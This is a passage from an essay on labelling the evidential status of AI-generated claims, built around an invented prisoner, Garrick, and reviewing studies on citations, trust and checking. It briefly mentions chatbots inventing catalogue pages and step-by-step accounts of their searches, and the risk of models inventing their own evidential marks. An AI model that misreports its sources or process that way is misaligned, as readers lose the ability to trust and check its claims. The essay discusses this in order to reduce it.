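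A field can be filled in and still be wrong. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes a memory that labels each entry as an observation, an attributed report or a hypothesis, and notes that the label does not certify that the entry is correct. The sources attached to an entry may also be incomplete, so *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks a memory against the wider conversation as well as its citations before treating it as unsupported.

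A system can also lose data when it updates its memory. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which proposes a rival system, lists mem0's provenance as "lost on update" because new facts overwrite old ones. The rival system adds new entries and keeps the old ones, which takes more storage. In their survey of tracing in AI agents, Wang and colleagues describe a general tension between keeping memory compact and keeping the history needed for accountability.

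In a chain of agents, it is safer to keep each claim's status in data that the software controls and the agents cannot rewrite. Each agent should receive the status as a plain-language label beside the claim, with a rule for using it. If a label is missing, the software should treat the claim's status as unknown, because treating it as recorded would give false assurance whenever a label was lost.

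When someone copies a sentence into a chapter, the data on its evidential status will not be copied with it. The software should therefore write the status into the sentence itself before the text leaves the system, as in "No document records where Garrick went, but he may have gone home."

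## Whether marks help readers and when to use them

"No document records where Garrick went, but he may have gone home" is nine words longer than "Garrick went home". The added length is justified only if readers use the extra information, for example to decide which claims to check or to avoid mistakes. Experiments suggest that marks can make people warier of a model's answers, but there is less evidence that they make people check more.

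### The case for marking

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice set out maxims that people expect one another to follow in conversation. One is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A plain statement therefore suggests that the speaker has evidence for it, so a model that states Garrick's homecoming as plainly as his date of entry misleads its reader, even if he did go home.

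Grice also expected speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, and the two maxims can conflict. In one of his examples, a man planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". He needs a more specific answer, but the speaker has no evidence for any particular town. A model could likewise stop at Garrick's release, or it could give the fuller answer with a mark that shows how little evidence supports it.

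Later philosophers disagree about how much support a plain statement needs. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. Suppose a lottery has been drawn but the winner hasn't been announced, and a friend who knows only the odds tells you flatly that your one ticket in a million lost. The remark is improper, although it is almost certainly true. Matthew Weiner, who thinks an assertion only has to be true, replied in 2005 that the remark is improper because it suggests inside information. On either account, the friend could fix it by adding "going by the odds", which marks the claim's status.

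Jennifer Lackey's 2007 standard is easier to apply to a model. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and the speaker must make it at least partly for that reason. Lackey thinks this standard is met by a teacher who privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution because the evidence favours it. Garrick's homecoming fails the first condition. A claim may fail the second if a model recalls it and then attaches a citation that played no part in producing it.

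Philosophers wrote these standards for people, but the practical argument for marks holds even if a program owes its readers nothing. In the invented test, 15 of the 100 claims were gap-filled. A historian with time to check 20 claims would find about 3 of the gap-filled ones by checking at random. Starting with the claims that the first model marked as gap-filled, then moving on to those it marked as inferred, would find about 5. Using the more cautious model's marks in the same way would find between 9 and 10. Even marks with many errors can save time if readers use them.

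### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version in October 2026 that groups the rules under five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists the third as "Be honest and transparent". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that description by writing "I'm fairly sure Garrick was released", which expresses confidence but doesn't tell the reader whether a document records the release.

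According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which are one cause of gap-filling. The question "What did Garrick do when he got home?" contains such a premise, and a model that points this out doesn't have to invent an answer.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier includes examples of good and bad answers, some of which involve evidential status. In one, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The bad answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension." The good answer gives the same condition as a typical cause, mentions that there are others and explains when to see a doctor. Only the good answer makes clear that the diagnosis is an inference from a symptom. In another example, the model names the organisation that reported some test scores before giving them and adds a citation.

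The same document tells models to keep source information with data when they pass it to a tool that accepts such information. This is meant to protect private data, but software could also use the information to produce marks for readers.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. Openness about reasoning is the closest of these to marking evidential status, because an honest account of how Claude reached its conclusion about Garrick's release would mention the missing name. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere statements, not fiction or role-play that a user has requested, so Claude would not need to mark every sentence of an imagined ending that a historian asked for.

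Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For marking, a specific rule has the advantage of being easier to test. Testers could count violations of "name the source or premises of every claim about the user's documents" far more easily than failures to be transparent. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and only tests can show how the models actually behave.

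### Forms a mark can take

The main ways to display a mark have different weaknesses. The examples mark Garrick's homecoming, except for the link example, which marks his release because a link needs a source.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | No document records it, but he may have gone home. | It lengthens the sentence. |
| Brackets | He went home [no source]. | Readers need to know what the bracket covers. |
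| Colour | The sentence has orange shading. | Readers need a key, and copying may remove it. |
| Link | He had left by January.¹ | It looks like support even if nobody opens it. |
| Expandable evidence | A click on the sentence opens the roll and a list of assumptions. | Many readers may never click. |

Links are common in current products. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, released to developers in November 2026, that can search an index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. Since 2025, Anthropic has offered developers a feature that links parts of an answer to exact passages in the documents they supply. Both point readers to a source, but a link alone doesn't show whether the claim repeats the passage or draws a conclusion from it.

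In 2023 Google added a button to its Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, that compared an answer with search results and used colours to show what it found. Green meant the search had found similar content. Orange meant it had found either different content or nothing relevant, which are very different results for a historian. Google also warned that the linked page was not necessarily the one the model had used.

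In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues on words for likelihood, the official ranges helped readers far more in brackets than behind a link, which suggests that marks work better when readers can see them without clicking.

### Effects on trust

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that combines colour with expandable evidence. Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of the papers against critical reviewers. The researchers could question a chatbot about the papers while they worked.

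Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation display for the other, in random order. With the ordinary display, clicking a sentence in the chatbot's answer opened the source passage. PaperTrail divided the answer into claims. Teal cards showed matching claims from the papers, and red cards showed relevant claims that the answer had left out, with supporting passages. A bar showed what share of the relevant claims the answer covered.

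| Average | Citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |
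| Messages to the chatbot | 3.7 | 4.1 | No |

Trust fell by 0.54 points. The reported test implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.0 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

It is also unclear which part of the display lowered trust. A short answer about four long papers must leave out most of their claims, so participants would have seen red cards even when the answer contained no errors. The program flagged possibly unsupported evidence by measuring how similar its wording and subject were to passages in the papers. This method can fail to flag a statement that contradicts its source, since "Garrick was released" and "Garrick was not released" are very similar.

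Other displays, such as citations, can raise trust without good reason. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a large, representative US sample and found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

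Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed the system's confidence, and it lowered trust whether that confidence was high or low. Readers may therefore take a coloured mark as a warning whatever it means, so a green "recorded" mark might not reassure them.

### Effects on checking

Although the participants in the PaperTrail study trusted the model less, they changed its text no more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured this by comparing the draft with the edited version, ignoring common words such as "the":

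similarity = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced ÷ words in the longer version).

This measures how much people edited, not how well they checked. In a draft with 150 counted words, someone who spent ten minutes confirming that a Mars base needed a crew of 36, not 50, and then corrected that one number would score 0.99. Someone who replaced one word for style would get the same score. The number of clicks comes closer to measuring checking. It rose by half, but it varied so much between people that the increase could easily be due to chance.

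The study could also have missed a modest increase in checking. With 26 people each using both displays, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

The paper suggests that learning a new interface may have taken attention away from the editing, or that seeing the evidence may have made people trust the system as a whole. Alternatively, some participants may have come to trust the model more and others less. Time was also short, since the researchers suggested about 20 minutes for each task and the chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a new question.

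The sample may make readers look more diligent than they are. Of the 38 people who finished the study, the researchers excluded 12 for rushing through without using the display, entering gibberish or giving up because the system was slow. Excluding them makes sense when testing how well a display works for people who use it, but ordinary readers also rush, and some of those excluded may have been the most likely to ignore a mark.

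Ding and colleagues recorded whether people opened the citations, and those who did trusted the answers less. This is encouraging, since checking a random citation ought to lower trust. But people chose whether to check, so those already suspicious may have been more likely to open the citations.

### Effects on accuracy

The case for marks is strongest if they help people reach correct conclusions, and some of the better evidence that they do comes from marks of confidence. In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more of the questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then,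 but the study shows that brief expressions of uncertainty can improve people's decisions.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, compares models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. Readers saw each answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence.

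Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, even when the answers were no more accurate. Any mark that comes with reasoning carries this risk. A paragraph on why released prisoners usually went home could make Garrick's homecoming more convincing, even under the label "gap-filled". Briefly listing the missing evidence would be safer.

Sources may help readers more than explanations do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones.

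That seems to conflict with the finding that even random citations raise trust. The difference may come from the kinds of sources the studies used. A reader who opens a genuine source can find out that the answer is wrong, while a random citation can only make the answer look well supported. Before displaying a link, software should check that the cited passage exists and supports the claim. It should also show the relevant line beside the claim, so the reader can compare them without opening the source.

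The PaperTrail study did not measure whether participants corrected errors in the drafts. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too much, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they had.

### What readers assume about unmarked claims

Marking some claims can make readers trust the unmarked ones more than they should. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the *implied truth effect*. In their second experiment, 1,568 Americans decided which news headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows the proportion of false headlines they would have considered sharing.

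| | Headlines tagged "false" | Untagged false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | – | 29.8% |
| Some false headlines tagged | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Some true headlines also tagged as true | 13.7% | 26.9% |

The "false" tags worked on tagged headlines but made people more willing to share untagged false headlines. Tagging some headlines as true removed this side effect, because readers could no longer assume that an untagged headline had passed a check.

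A missing mark is a kind of silence, so the formula for historians' arguments from silence applies to it. Let *p* be the share of claims that are gap-filled and *d* the chance that the model marks a gap-filled claim, assuming that it never puts that mark on other claims. In the invented test, *p* was 0.15 and *d*, the first model's recall, was 0.27, so 0.15 × 0.73 ÷ (1 − 0.15 × 0.27), or about 11 per cent, of the unmarked claims would be gap-filled. Readers would have good reason to trust an unmarked claim slightly more than they would without marks, but not to treat it as recorded. If the model marked nine in ten gap-filled claims, the figure would fall to 1.7 per cent, and readers could reasonably be less cautious about unmarked claims.

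One remedy is to mark every claim, including the recorded ones. But a false "recorded" mark is more misleading than no mark, and in the test 12 per cent of the claims with that mark had no source. Another remedy is to state a default once, such as "Unless marked, every statement comes from the register." The software must then check every unmarked claim against the register. If it hasn't, the model should instead write "Unmarked statements have not been checked."

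### Clutter

Marks also make an answer harder to use. In the PaperTrail study, usability scores fell by more than half a point, and participants' comments suggested that the extra information crowded the page. Their ratings of mental workload barely changed, so they may have disliked the display without finding the task harder.

Readers may never open hidden detail, so the few words that would change how they use a claim belong in the sentence itself. The page number, assumptions and search history can go behind a click. For Garrick's release, the sentence could be "His name is missing from the January roll, so he had probably left." A reader who wants to know whether the roll included the infirmary can open the detail.

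Combining marks also helps. If six sentences in a row come from the register, one introductory phrase can cover them all. The model needs a new mark only when the kind of support changes.

### Marks that the model invents

A model that can't reliably tell where its claims came from might invent marks, as chatbots have invented catalogue pages and step-by-step accounts of their searches. This is a strong reason not to rely on a model's unaided report.

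However, software can check most of the labels without querying the model. A program can search the register for the date of entry, and a second model can examine the premises given for Garrick's release. These checks can also fail, but testers can measure how often they do.

If software can't separate recalled claims from gap-filled ones well, it should use one label for both, such as "no source at hand". The reader would learn less, but would still know to look for a source.

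### Choosing marks for the setting

Whether to include a doubtful claim depends on what happens if the reader overlooks the mark. Let *q* be the chance that the claim is true, *B* the benefit if it is, *H* the harm if the reader relies on it and it is false, and *m* the chance that the reader misses the mark. As a rough rule, the model should include the claim only if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*mH*.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *B* is 1 and readers miss one mark in five. For a historian, a false claim might do three times as much harm as a true one does good, so *H* is 3. The left side is then 0.5 and the right side is 0.3, so the model should include the claim with a mark. Without a mark, *m* is 1 and the right side rises to 1.5, so the model should leave the claim out. For a patient, *H* might be 100. The right side is then 10 even with a mark, so the model should leave the claim out.

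| | Casual answers | Medical or legal advice | Historical writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to mark | The answer as a whole | Every claim the advice depends on | Every change in the kind of support |
| Form | A short phrase | Words, with the source passage in view | Words in the sentence, with details in a note |
| Gap-filled claims | Usually leave out | Leave out and describe the gap | Include if useful and clearly marked |

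Someone who asks a chatbot where Millbank Prison stood probably wants one sentence. "From memory, beside the Thames in London" is enough, because the user can easily check it and an error would do little harm. If the user then asks for directions to the site, the model should search for a source before answering.

Medical advice needs separate marks for the patient's record, the medical evidence and the model's conclusion. For example, if a record lists a penicillin allergy and a reference work classifies amoxicillin as a penicillin, the model can infer that the patient should avoid amoxicillin. Citations to medical literature, like those in OpenAI's healthcare versions, cover only the medical evidence. If the record doesn't mention allergies, the model should write "The record has no entry for allergies", which prompts the doctor to ask, rather than "The patient has no allergies".

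A general disclaimer doesn't show a doctor or lawyer which claims to check. The 2025 version of the Model Spec called for a short one on sensitive topics, advising the user to seek professional help where appropriate. That advice is sensible, but it applies equally to every sentence in an answer. In a legal answer, the model should show the passage it relies on from each case. If it only recalls the case, it should state this beside the case's name, so that a lawyer knows to find the judgment before citing it.

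Historical writing can include more conjecture, because readers expect some and have time to consider it. While drafting, a historian can use colours and expandable evidence to see which parts of Garrick's life depend on the roll. The published text needs words and notes, since colours and pop-ups may be lost in print. Each mark should be in the sentence it applies to, not in a general warning like the one in Davis's introduction to *The Return of Martin Guerre*.
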